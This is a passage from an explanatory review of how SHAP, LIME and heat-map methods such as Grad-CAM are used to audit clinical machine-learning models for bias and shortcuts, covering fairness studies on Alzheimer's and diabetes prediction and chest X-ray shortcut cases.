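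*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses both comparisons to support the claim that a clinical model is fair. The study addresses bias in diagnostic labels. Black Americans are almost twice as likely as white Americans to have Alzheimer's disease, but only 34% more likely to have a diagnosis in Medicare claims. A model that treated every undiagnosed patient as healthy would learn this bias.

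The researchers used the records of 97,403 patients at UCLA Health, of whom 4,250 had a recorded diagnosis, and treated the others as unlabelled. They built the model in four steps:

1. They identified patients whose records looked least like those of diagnosed patients, and labelled them negative.
2. They gave provisional labels to many of the remaining patients. In each racial or ethnic group they added positive labels to bring the share of positives close to the prevalence estimated by population studies, such as 18.6% for Black patients and 10% for white patients.
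3. They trained the final model on the combined labels.
4. They chose a separate cut-off for each group, so that the number of patients flagged matched the number of known and probable cases.

Tran and colleagues compared white patients' SHAP values for the 20 most important inputs with those of Black, Hispanic and East Asian patients in one test set. The average absolute values differed significantly only for cancer screening, length of the medical record and a category of immunological findings. The correlations between inputs and SHAP values did not differ significantly, with p-values of 0.84, 0.43 and 0.2. The researchers concluded that these results reinforced the fairness of the model's predictions.

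They only weakly support that conclusion, since f = Z would also produce equal absolute values and equal correlations. A non-significant difference is also weak evidence of similarity when one group is small, and only 6% of the patients were Black. Two of the three exceptions, cancer screening and record length, reflect contact with the health system, so they could be proxies for access to care. The SHAP values explain the model's score, but the decision to flag a patient also depends on the group's cut-off.

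The study's direct measures of fairness are more informative. The new model's sensitivity (true positive rate) was between 0.77 and 0.81 in all four groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 for a conventional model trained on recorded diagnoses. The average difference in sensitivity between Black and white patients was zero for the new model and 0.06 for the conventional one, but the new model's 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 0.12, which allows for a sizeable gap in either direction. When the researchers changed only the recorded race or ethnicity in the test data, the new model's sensitivity changed by at most 3%.

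These measures counted undiagnosed patients as true cases if they had certain related diagnoses or medications, so the measures may share some of the errors in the records. A check against genetic risk avoids that problem but was inconclusive for Black patients. Those the model flagged had slightly lower genetic risk scores than those it did not (3.83 versus 3.96), but the scores came from studies of people of European descent and may not work well for other populations.

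Patient groups can also have similar SHAP values but unequal errors. In *Listening for Alzheimer's clues*, Blazquez-Folch, Calm and colleagues (2026) trained models on about three minutes of speech from each of 2,320 people at a memory clinic in Barcelona. They added up SHAP values within broad types of speech feature, such as acoustic and lexical, and found no significant difference between women and men for any model. Yet women made up 75.4% of the people misclassified by the model that separated mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's dementia, compared with 64.9% of the dataset. The SHAP comparison did not reveal this excess, which might have arisen because some of the women were harder to diagnose rather than because the model used a sex cue.

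Other clinical studies also use SHAP alongside fairness audits. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Predicting Early Onset Hypertension in the US* ranks predictors within demographic subgroups and separately measures gaps in error rates. *Literature‐informed ensemble machine learning for three‐year diabetic kidney disease risk prediction* counts a difference in AUC of more than 0.03 as a fairness violation and uses SHAP to look for possible sources of bias. It measures importance by the average absolute SHAP value, which omits the sign an auditor needs to find a proxy like Z.

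### Do importance rankings change when a model becomes fairer?

If rankings of inputs by SHAP value are a good guide to bias, they should change when a developer removes the bias. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) tested this in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, using datasets on urinary tract infections in feverish young children, major bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat, and reoffending by defendants scored with COMPAS. They trained a logistic regression, two kinds of tree-based model and a neural network on each dataset.

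They then retrained every model under a constraint that pushed true and false positive rates to be more similar between Black and non-Black people. The error gap in the table is the larger of the differences in those two rates. The last column gives the correlation between the input rankings before and after retraining, where 1 means an identical order. Each range covers the four models.

| Dataset | Inputs | Error gap before | Error gap after | Rank correlation |
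|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | 7 | 0.29 to 0.54 | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.61 to 0.96 |
| Reoffending | 9 | 0.31 to 0.40 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.67 to 0.95 |
| Bleeding | 210 | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.91 to 0.96 |

Anderson and Visweswaran conclude that making a model fairer can significantly alter its rankings, sometimes differently for different groups. For the infection network, the correlation between rankings before and after the fairness constraint was 0.57 among Black children and 0.75 among other children. But the constraint also reduced that network's sensitivity from 0.53 to 0.01, so it identified almost no positive cases.

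Their significance test also exaggerates the changes. They tested whether the two rankings were correlated at all, and treated a non-significant result as evidence that the rankings differed. With only seven inputs, even a correlation of 0.93 counted as a difference at their strictest threshold. The correlations themselves are a better guide, and many are high.

The high correlations matter more to an auditor because they show that a very unfair model and a much fairer one can have almost the same input ranking. The logistic regression for reoffending had an error gap of at least 0.31 before retraining and at most 0.07 afterwards, yet its input rankings before and after retraining had a correlation of 0.95.

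### Splitting the gap between groups

An auditor can find the source of a gap in average scores by keeping the signs of the SHAP values. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in the software's documentation, describes the method. For each input, the auditor averages the SHAP values within each group and subtracts one average from the other. Write f̄₁ and f̄₀ for the average scores of the two groups, and φ̄ᵢ,₁ and φ̄ᵢ,₀ for the average SHAP values of input i. Then

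f̄₁ − f̄₀ = Σ ( φ̄ᵢ,₁ − φ̄ᵢ,₀ )

where the sum runs over all inputs. The equation holds because each patient's SHAP values add up to the score minus the overall average, which is the same for both groups and cancels out. For f = Z, the part for Z is 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6 and the part for A is zero. (Conditional SHAP would assign 0.3 to each.)

*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) uses Shapley values to divide the gap between two groups' average scores among the model's features. It multiplies each patient's score by 1/p in one group and by −1/p in the other, where p is the share of all patients who belong to that patient's group. The new scores average to the gap, so their Shapley values, averaged over patients, also add up to it.

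*Explainable machine learning for health disparities* (Kambara, Chukka and colleagues, 2025) shows such a split in clinical data on type 2 diabetes. Using records from All of Us, a large US research programme, the team trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on 22 inputs and averaged the SHAP values within each group. The table gives the results in percentage points of predicted risk, and the last two columns show the other groups' averages minus the white average.

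| | White | Black | Hispanic | Black minus white | Hispanic minus white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.2 | +2.6 | +2.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Waist circumference | −0.9 | +2.2 | −0.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Education | −0.7 | +1.5 | +1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Haemoglobin | −0.4 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Average predicted risk | 29.9 | 41.5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 8.8 |

Income accounts for about a third of the gap between Black and white participants. Comparing absolute values would have made the groups look much more alike, because the same seven inputs, led by waist circumference and age, were the most important in all three.

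Kambara and colleagues wanted to explain differences in disease, not to audit a model for bias. Diabetes was more common among Black participants in the programme (31.7%, against 20.7% of white participants), so a model that predicted equal risk would have been wrong about the recorded diagnoses. The split identifies income and education as inputs through which predicted risk differs by race, but it does not show whether a model should use them. The random forest needed complete records, which only 44,056 of the 198,950 participants had, and diabetes was considerably more common among the Black and Hispanic participants in this subset.

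### What the split can and cannot separate

The SHAP tutorial tests the method on simulated loan applicants, where the causes of every gap are known. True default rates are the same for women and men. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the model predicts a higher risk of default for women, and the method attributes the gap to reported income. It would do the same if women really earned less, so the auditor has to find out separately whether the recorded values are wrong. Similarly, if one group of hospital patients had lower recorded oxygen levels, the cause might be worse lungs or the measuring device.

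The split can also expose biases that cancel each other out. One simulation under-reports both women's defaults and their job histories. The first error makes women look safer and the second makes them look riskier, so there is no measurable gap in average scores, but the split shows two large parts with opposite signs. A woman affected by only one of the errors still gets the wrong score, even though the errors cancel out in the average for women.

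Errors in the recorded outcome appear in the split only if the model has an input that can stand in for sex. When the simulation under-reports women's defaults and no input is correlated with sex, the model predicts the same risk for women and men. Adding a shopping score correlated with sex produces a gap, which the split assigns to that score. The score contains no error, but the model uses it to reproduce the error in the recorded defaults.

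The tutorial separates these cases by temporarily adding sex to the model's inputs. The part of the gap attributed to the shopping score then shifts to sex, which shows that it came from an error in the outcome labels. The part attributed to job history does not shift, which shows that it came from an error in that input. This inference is valid in the simulation because sex has no effect on true default. In medicine, sex and age often affect disease risk, so attribution that shifts to them could reflect biology as well as faulty labels.

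*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out that splitting the gap by input also ignores the causal links between inputs. For example, poverty might raise a patient's risk of diabetes, and diabetes might damage the kidneys. If the model uses only a kidney measurement, the split attributes the whole gap to that measurement. The overview describes an alternative that divides the gap among the causal paths from the protected characteristic to the outcome, but this requires knowing those paths.

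*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) extends the split to other measures, such as the difference in true positive rates, and adds a significance test for each input's contribution. The paper demonstrates the method on census income data. In most versions of the method, age and working hours put women at a disadvantage, while marital status disadvantages men.

They also recommend looking at each group's value before subtracting, because the difference alone does not distinguish between two situations. Suppose a high score gives access to extra care. If an input raises both groups' scores but one group's more, reducing its influence narrows the gap by lowering both groups' scores. If it raises one group's scores and lowers the other's, reducing its influence helps the disadvantaged group by raising its scores.

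### Guessing the group from the attributions

Averages can still hide differences in how the values are distributed or combined. Mougan and colleagues therefore use all the SHAP values together. By their definition, a model achieves "equal treatment" if its SHAP values are statistically independent of the protected characteristic. They test for this as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data, or take a model that already exists.
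2. Calculate SHAP values for the patients in a second part, leaving out any value for the protected characteristic itself.
3. Train another model, called the inspector, to predict each patient's group from these values.
4. Measure the inspector's AUC on a third part of the data. If the SHAP values carry no information about the group, the AUC should be 0.5 apart from chance variation, and a significance test shows whether it is further from 0.5 than chance would explain.
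5. If it is, examine the inspector to see which inputs it relies on.

For f = Z, the probability that a random patient from the protected group has a higher SHAP value for Z than a random patient outside it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two values are equal with probability 0.32, and ties count as half, so the inspector's AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 and the test detects the proxy.

Equal treatment guarantees demographic parity because the SHAP values add up to the score minus a constant. If the values taken together are independent of the group, so is their sum. Mougan Navarro (2025) uses a simple model in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* to prove that checking the inputs one at a time gives no such guarantee. A clinical version would add one point for one symptom and subtract one for another. Half of each group has each symptom, but patients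 in the first group have both symptoms or neither, while patients in the second have exactly one. Everyone in the first group scores 0, and everyone in the second scores +1 or −1. The SHAP values for each symptom are still distributed the same way in both groups. The average score is also the same, so splitting the gap in averages between the symptoms would not reveal the difference either.

An inspector that uses the two values in combination, as a decision tree can, can identify the groups perfectly in this example. A logistic regression would do no better than chance, because no weighted sum of the two values separates the groups. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression in their main experiments, so a result near 0.5 from such an inspector is not conclusive.

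The test can distinguish information that a model receives from information that it uses. In an experiment with 10,000 simulated records, Mougan and colleagues gave a model an input that was correlated with the protected group but irrelevant to the outcome. An inspector trained on the inputs could identify the group, but the AUC of an inspector trained on SHAP values stayed close to 0.5. On models that predicted income from US census data, the test was more sensitive to racial differences than an inspector trained only on the predictions, and it identified education as an important proxy. Choosing interventional or conditional SHAP made almost no difference on these data, and in one comparison both gave an AUC of 0.736. The test needs no outcome data, so a hospital could run it before learning which patients became ill.

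A high AUC is harder to interpret. The model f = Z gives the same score to any two patients with the same Z, whichever group they belong to, but the inspector can still beat chance because Z is more common in one group than in the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* nevertheless describes any result better than chance as proof that the model treats groups differently. The inspector's AUC, like the conditional SHAP value of A, would be the same if Z marked the disease itself.

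The AUC also does not measure how much the proxy affects the model's scores. If a model gave Z a hundredth of the weight, the SHAP values would be +0.005 and −0.005, and an inspector free to rescale them could separate the groups just as well. But the gap in average scores due to Z would be 0.006 instead of 0.6. An auditor who runs the test should therefore also split the gap by input to see how much each one contributes.

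### When explanations are less accurate for one group

Explanations can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them, because they can be less accurate for some groups than for others. LIME's fidelity is how closely its simple linear model reproduces the clinical model's scores. If fidelity is lower for one group, a difference between the groups' explanations may come from LIME rather than from the clinical model.

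If a model's score rises steadily with blood pressure in men but jumps at a threshold in women, a straight line will reproduce the men's scores almost exactly but fit poorly for women near the threshold. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that found the quality of both LIME and SHAP explanations differed by race and gender, including in hospital records. It then uses simulations to look for the causes.

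One simulation removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data if their value of a certain input was below a threshold, so the model had to extrapolate to such people in testing. Another made the relationship between an input and the outcome increasingly different between the groups. A third left out an input that affected the outcome. All three changes increased the disparities in explanation quality. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models, because neural networks capture more of the patterns that a straight line cannot reproduce.

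Researchers have tried to repair LIME. Dai and colleagues changed the quantity that LIME minimises by adding a penalty for unequal fidelity. Balagopalan and colleagues balanced the number of people from each group and used a training method that gives extra weight to cases an initial fit gets wrong. Mhasawade and colleagues report that this second approach helped for neural networks on data about income, law-school admissions and hospital patients, but not on data about reoffending. Balagopalan and colleagues also found smaller gaps when the underlying model used only features that carried no information about the protected characteristic. Restricting the features changes the model instead of the explanation, so it doesn't help an auditor assess a model already in use.

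Comparisons of LIME explanations also need enough patients. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan, 2026) compared LIME weights for women and men before and after adjusting the training data to reduce sex bias. Before the adjustment, the two sexes had no significant features in common. Afterwards they shared several, including a measure of caregiving ability and shrinkage in one brain region. The researchers interpret this as a convergence in the model's diagnostic reasoning. But they compared only three women and five men, chosen because the original model misclassified them and the adjusted one did not. The original model also had very little sex bias to remove, since it diagnosed Alzheimer's at almost the same rate in women as in men (a ratio of 0.997).

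## What does a class activation map show in a medical image?

The brightness of one pixel means little by itself, so explanations of image models usually mark a region on a heat map instead of identifying a variable. Class activation maps are a popular kind of heat map because they reuse a calculation the network already performs.

### From channels to a map

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters. Each filter slides across the previous layer's output and responds where a particular pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones respond to larger structures. DenseNet-121, which many chest X-ray studies use, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, one for each channel, so a channel is a small map of where one pattern occurs and how strongly. The network averages each channel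 over the grid to get 1,024 features, and the final layer weights these and adds them up.

Write Aₖ(i,j) for the value of channel k in cell (i,j), wₖ for the channel's weight and Z for the number of cells. The score for a disease is

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j)

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that one can do the two sums in the other order:

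S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j)

M is the class activation map. It has one value per cell, and the average of those values is the score, apart from any constant the final layer adds.

This works only if the network ends with an average followed by a single weighted sum. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to other convolutional networks by replacing the weight with a gradient, the rate at which the score rises as a channel's value rises:

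αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i,j)

L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j))

For the simpler kind of network, αₖ is wₖ divided by Z, so Grad-CAM gives the original map, scaled down and with its negative values set to zero. Software then stretches the grid smoothly over the image and colours it.

In an example with a 2 by 2 grid and two channels, channel one is [0 4; 2 0], reading row by row, and has a weight of 0.5. Channel two is [5 0; 0 5] and has a weight of −0.2.

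| Cell | Channel one | Channel two | Weighted sum | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |

The doctor sees the map [0 2; 1 0], with a bright patch at the top right and a fainter one at the bottom left.

### What the map leaves out

Grad-CAM removes negative values, so the finished map doesn't show evidence against the disease. In the example, the weighted sums average 0.25, which is the network's score, but the values on the map average 0.75. Two-thirds of the evidence for the disease was cancelled by evidence that the map does not show. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they wanted to locate objects, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. But a model that underdiagnoses women might do so because some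 feature of female anatomy lowers its score, and a standard Grad-CAM map would leave that feature blank. An auditor can make that feature visible by reversing the sign of the gradients, which Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed.

The map also loses detail, because each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers about 2% of the image. The smooth colouring makes the grid look finer than it is. The values in a cell also depend on pixels well outside it, because every layer combines neighbouring positions.

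The map also doesn't show which pattern in a bright region mattered, because it adds all the channels together. Software usually rescales the colours to each map's own maximum, so a confident prediction and an uncertain one can look equally bright.

Grad-CAM can also miss features when a network's final layers treat positions differently. Suppose a channel raises the score when its pattern appears on the left of the image and lowers it by the same amount on the right. The channel's average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM leaves it out of the map even though the prediction depends on it.

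### Other kinds of heat map

A gradient map colours each pixel by how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Such maps are sharp but noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many copies of the image, each with random speckle added. Guided backpropagation reduces it by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network. Integrated Gradients needs a reference image, often a black one.

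SHAP and LIME can also explain images if the auditor first divides the image into patches, which serve as features, like the columns in a table. The software alters a patch by covering or blurring it. This is slow, and an X-ray with grey squares over it is as artificial as the impossible patients that interventional SHAP creates from tables.

The choice of map can affect whether anyone notices a shortcut. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared Grad-CAM with gradient maps for the same network. Both often highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which are clinically relevant. The finer gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations.

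### The cases that made the method's reputation

In one of the earliest examples, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to suspect that the network was relying on gender. They then checked the errors and found that it was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, which, together with the errors, confirmed their suspicion.

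The best-known medical example is a 2018 study of pneumonia detection by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. It used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking all the Mount Sinai patients above all the NIH patients gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites. Its class activation maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right.

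The heat maps explained the hospital classifier, so they showed only that the cue was available, though people often cite them as exposing a flawed pneumonia model. The evidence that pneumonia models used the cue came from comparing their performance on different groups of patients. The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of their patients, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals, and tested the resulting models on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

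| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospital helped predict the diagnosis, the better the models did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on, and they tended to do worse on X-rays from other hospitals. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that they identified it from the metal token. On average, 36 of the 49 grid cells were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty, so covering the tokens would not have removed the cue. The tokens stood out on the maps only after the researchers subtracted the map's average.

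A more direct case comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several teams reported detecting the disease accurately from chest X-rays after training models on X-rays of sick patients from one source and healthy patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model with 408 positive X-rays, mostly taken from figures in publications, and a large set of negative ones from the NIH. They made heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.

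They followed this up in three ways:

- They tested the model on X-rays from Spain, where it lost half of its predictive performance. Simpler models did no better, and neither did stricter labels, which made other explanations for the loss less likely.
- They trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It changed the lungs, but it also frequently added or removed markers.
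- They edited the images by hand. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the markers raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, enough to take a prediction from 0.1% to 99.9%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had as large an effect.

The last test is the most convincing because it changes the suspected cue and little else. The external test can miss some biased shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex about as well in X-rays from new hospitals as in X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on. If COVID-19 were more common in one sex everywhere, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

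Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such a system might appear to work well on a few X-rays, and that the problems became clear only across many images. A doctor who sees one map at a time would have trouble finding them.

### Does the map depend on the model?

A heat map that would look the same for any network cannot show what a particular network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrawing the map each time. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

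Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its hybrid with Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative values were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the object stayed visible, so a person could easily have mistaken the randomized network's map for a real explanation.

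The results differed on chest X-rays. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the weight test on eight methods using two datasets, one for collapsed lung and one for pneumonia. A method passed if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray. Five methods failed on the collapsed lung dataset and two on the pneumonia dataset. Grad-CAM passed on both, but so did guided backpropagation.

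According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome depends on the task and the data, which likely explains the disagreement. In its test on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. A method's result on everyday photographs is therefore a poor guide to its result on X-rays, and a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own model.

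Arun and colleagues also checked whether the maps were repeatable. They trained the same type of network twice from different random starting points and compared the maps for the same X-rays. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, most methods scored below 0.5 for collapsed lung. An auditor's findings may therefore no longer hold after the network is retrained. Low repeatability does not prove that a map is bad, because the two networks may have used different evidence.

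### Does the map find the disease?

Another test compares the map with the place where a radiologist sees the disease. Arun and colleagues scored maps from 0 to 1 on how well their brightest pixels matched the outlined area. For collapsed lung, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, and a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.404. A single map used for every patient, the average of all the outlines in the training data, scored 0.142. Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, scored higher, and it had failed the weight test.

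*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heat map methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding on a test set of X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same images independently. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower than the second group's. On an easier test, whether the brightest point fell anywhere inside the outline, it did 29% worse. The gap was widest for small findings and complicated shapes.

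The network was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. Tubes and wires are thin, and the map's grid is coarse. They are also some of the most common shortcuts in chest X-rays, so Grad-CAM is weak at locating some of the features an auditor most needs to find.

If a map matches the outlines poorly, it may misrepresent a sound model, or it may accurately represent a model that uses something other than the disease. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which was the case, because no one can from outlines alone. One solution is to plant a shortcut in the images, so that researchers know what the map should highlight.

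A finer grid does not necessarily help. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested Grad-CAM on eight brain-imaging tasks with known target regions, using maps from earlier layers as well as the last. Grad-CAM failed to locate the targets reliably at every layer, whereas SmoothGrad consistently found them.

### Transformers and newer models

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across all of them. By the last layer, the numbers stored for a patch may reflect something elsewhere in the image, so there is less reason to expect a map of those numbers to highlight the right place.

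Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared a transformer and a DenseNet-121 that were trained on NIH X-rays and had similar accuracy. On findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were spread almost evenly over the image and agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other. Yet Grad-CAM passed the weight test on both models, so a map can depend on everything the model has learned and still be a poor guide to where the disease is.

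Maps designed for transformers have had mixed results. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview, describes a study of collapsed lung that built maps from the transformer's attention weights (the numbers that set how much each patch draws on the others). These maps matched the abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM did, and doctors rated them higher. But in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, the LeGrad method did badly on the weight test. Randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted disease in between a third and two-thirds of the images, yet the maps still had a correlation above 0.93 with the originals.

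Heat maps appear even less reliable for vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether these models' heat maps overlapped with the finding more than randomly placed boxes did, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the answer. Every vision-language model tested failed at least one test. The ordinary X-ray classifiers included for comparison passed all three, which is some evidence for the reliability of heat maps for that older kind of model.

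*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends similar checks before anyone relies on Grad-CAM: stating which layer the map comes from, randomising the model's weights, hiding the highlighted pixels to see whether the score falls, and comparing the map with experts' annotations.

### Why a map on the right organ does not clear a model

Doctors tend to read a map that highlights the lungs as a sign that the prediction is sound. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether this sign is reliable by measuring how concentrated each map was on the chest. For the DenseNet, the concentration was about 1.6 times that of an evenly spread map, whether the model had correctly reported a disease or raised a false alarm. At the NIH, using this measure to separate correct reports from false alarms gave an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing, while the model's confidence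 gave 0.646. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the map measure gave a higher AUC of 0.618, but this was still lower than the AUC for confidence.

Detecting bias is harder still, because a demographic cue can lie in the same place as the disease. On a frontal X-ray, breast tissue overlaps the lower lungs, where fluid also collects. The top right cell of the worked example, which has a value of 2, could cover such an area. In one network, a channel that responds to fluid has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5. In another, the fluid channel and a channel that responds to breast tissue each have a value of 2 and a weight of 0.5. Both networks produce a 2 in that cell and the same map, but only the second would give a man a lower score than a woman with the same amount of fluid.

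Covering parts of the image is one way to test what a map suggests. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs in chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, then trained and tested networks on what was left. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs removed found only 2 of 35 conditions. The networks lost most of their accuracy on NIH X-rays, as expected if they had learned cues specific to the Spanish data. The experiment shows that there are cues outside the lungs. It is weaker evidence that a network trained on whole X-rays would use them, since that network could use the lungs instead.

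Masking cannot help if the cue is inside the organ, as in an example from the same study. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the size of the cup at its centre with the size of the whole disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. SHAP highlighted the disc, and networks did badly when the disc was missing, so both tests suggested a sound model. Sourget and colleagues then took a network trained on cut-out discs and slightly enlarged the cut-out for the glaucoma patients only, and the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was evidently sensitive to the size of the visible area, and may have been using disc size instead of the cup.

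Disc size varies between populations, so a model with this shortcut could make more errors in groups that were rare in its training data. A heat map would not reveal the problem, because it would highlight the optic disc in every patient.

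## Do explanation methods find a shortcut that researchers have planted?

To plant a shortcut, researchers add an artificial cue, such as a hospital's initials, to one class of training images before training a network on the full set. They then add the cue to new images. If the predictions change, the network relies on the cue, and a good explanation should point to it. They also train a second network without the cue to test for false alarms, because an explanation of its predictions should leave the cue out.

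Two studies of planted shortcuts seem to contradict each other. The first found explanation methods ineffective at exposing a shortcut the user did not already know about. The second, a year later, recommended using SHAP to check medical image models for shortcuts.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks for three tasks: placing a child in one of five stages of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted three cues, each tied to a single class. One was a tag with the letters "MGH", which they pasted onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The others were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

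To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the class the cue marked. They added the cue and measured the fraction of images that the network then assigned to that class. If the network moved 90 of 100 X-rays to the pre-puberty group once they carried the tag, the score would be 0.9. They called a network reliant if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

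They tested four kinds of heat map: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical and two unrelated photographs score close to zero. They made three main comparisons, and a variant of the third:

- **Cue known.** How closely does the reliant network's map of a tagged image match an ideal map that highlights only the tag? A high value is good.
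- **Cue unknown.** How similar are the two networks' maps of an untagged image? A high value is bad, because someone who saw only untagged images would have nothing to notice.
- **False alarm.** How similar are the two networks' maps of a tagged image? A high value is bad, because the clean network then appears to use the tag. The variant compares the clean network's map with the tag-only map.

The table gives the average results for the tag on hand X-rays.

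| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cue unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, between networks | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

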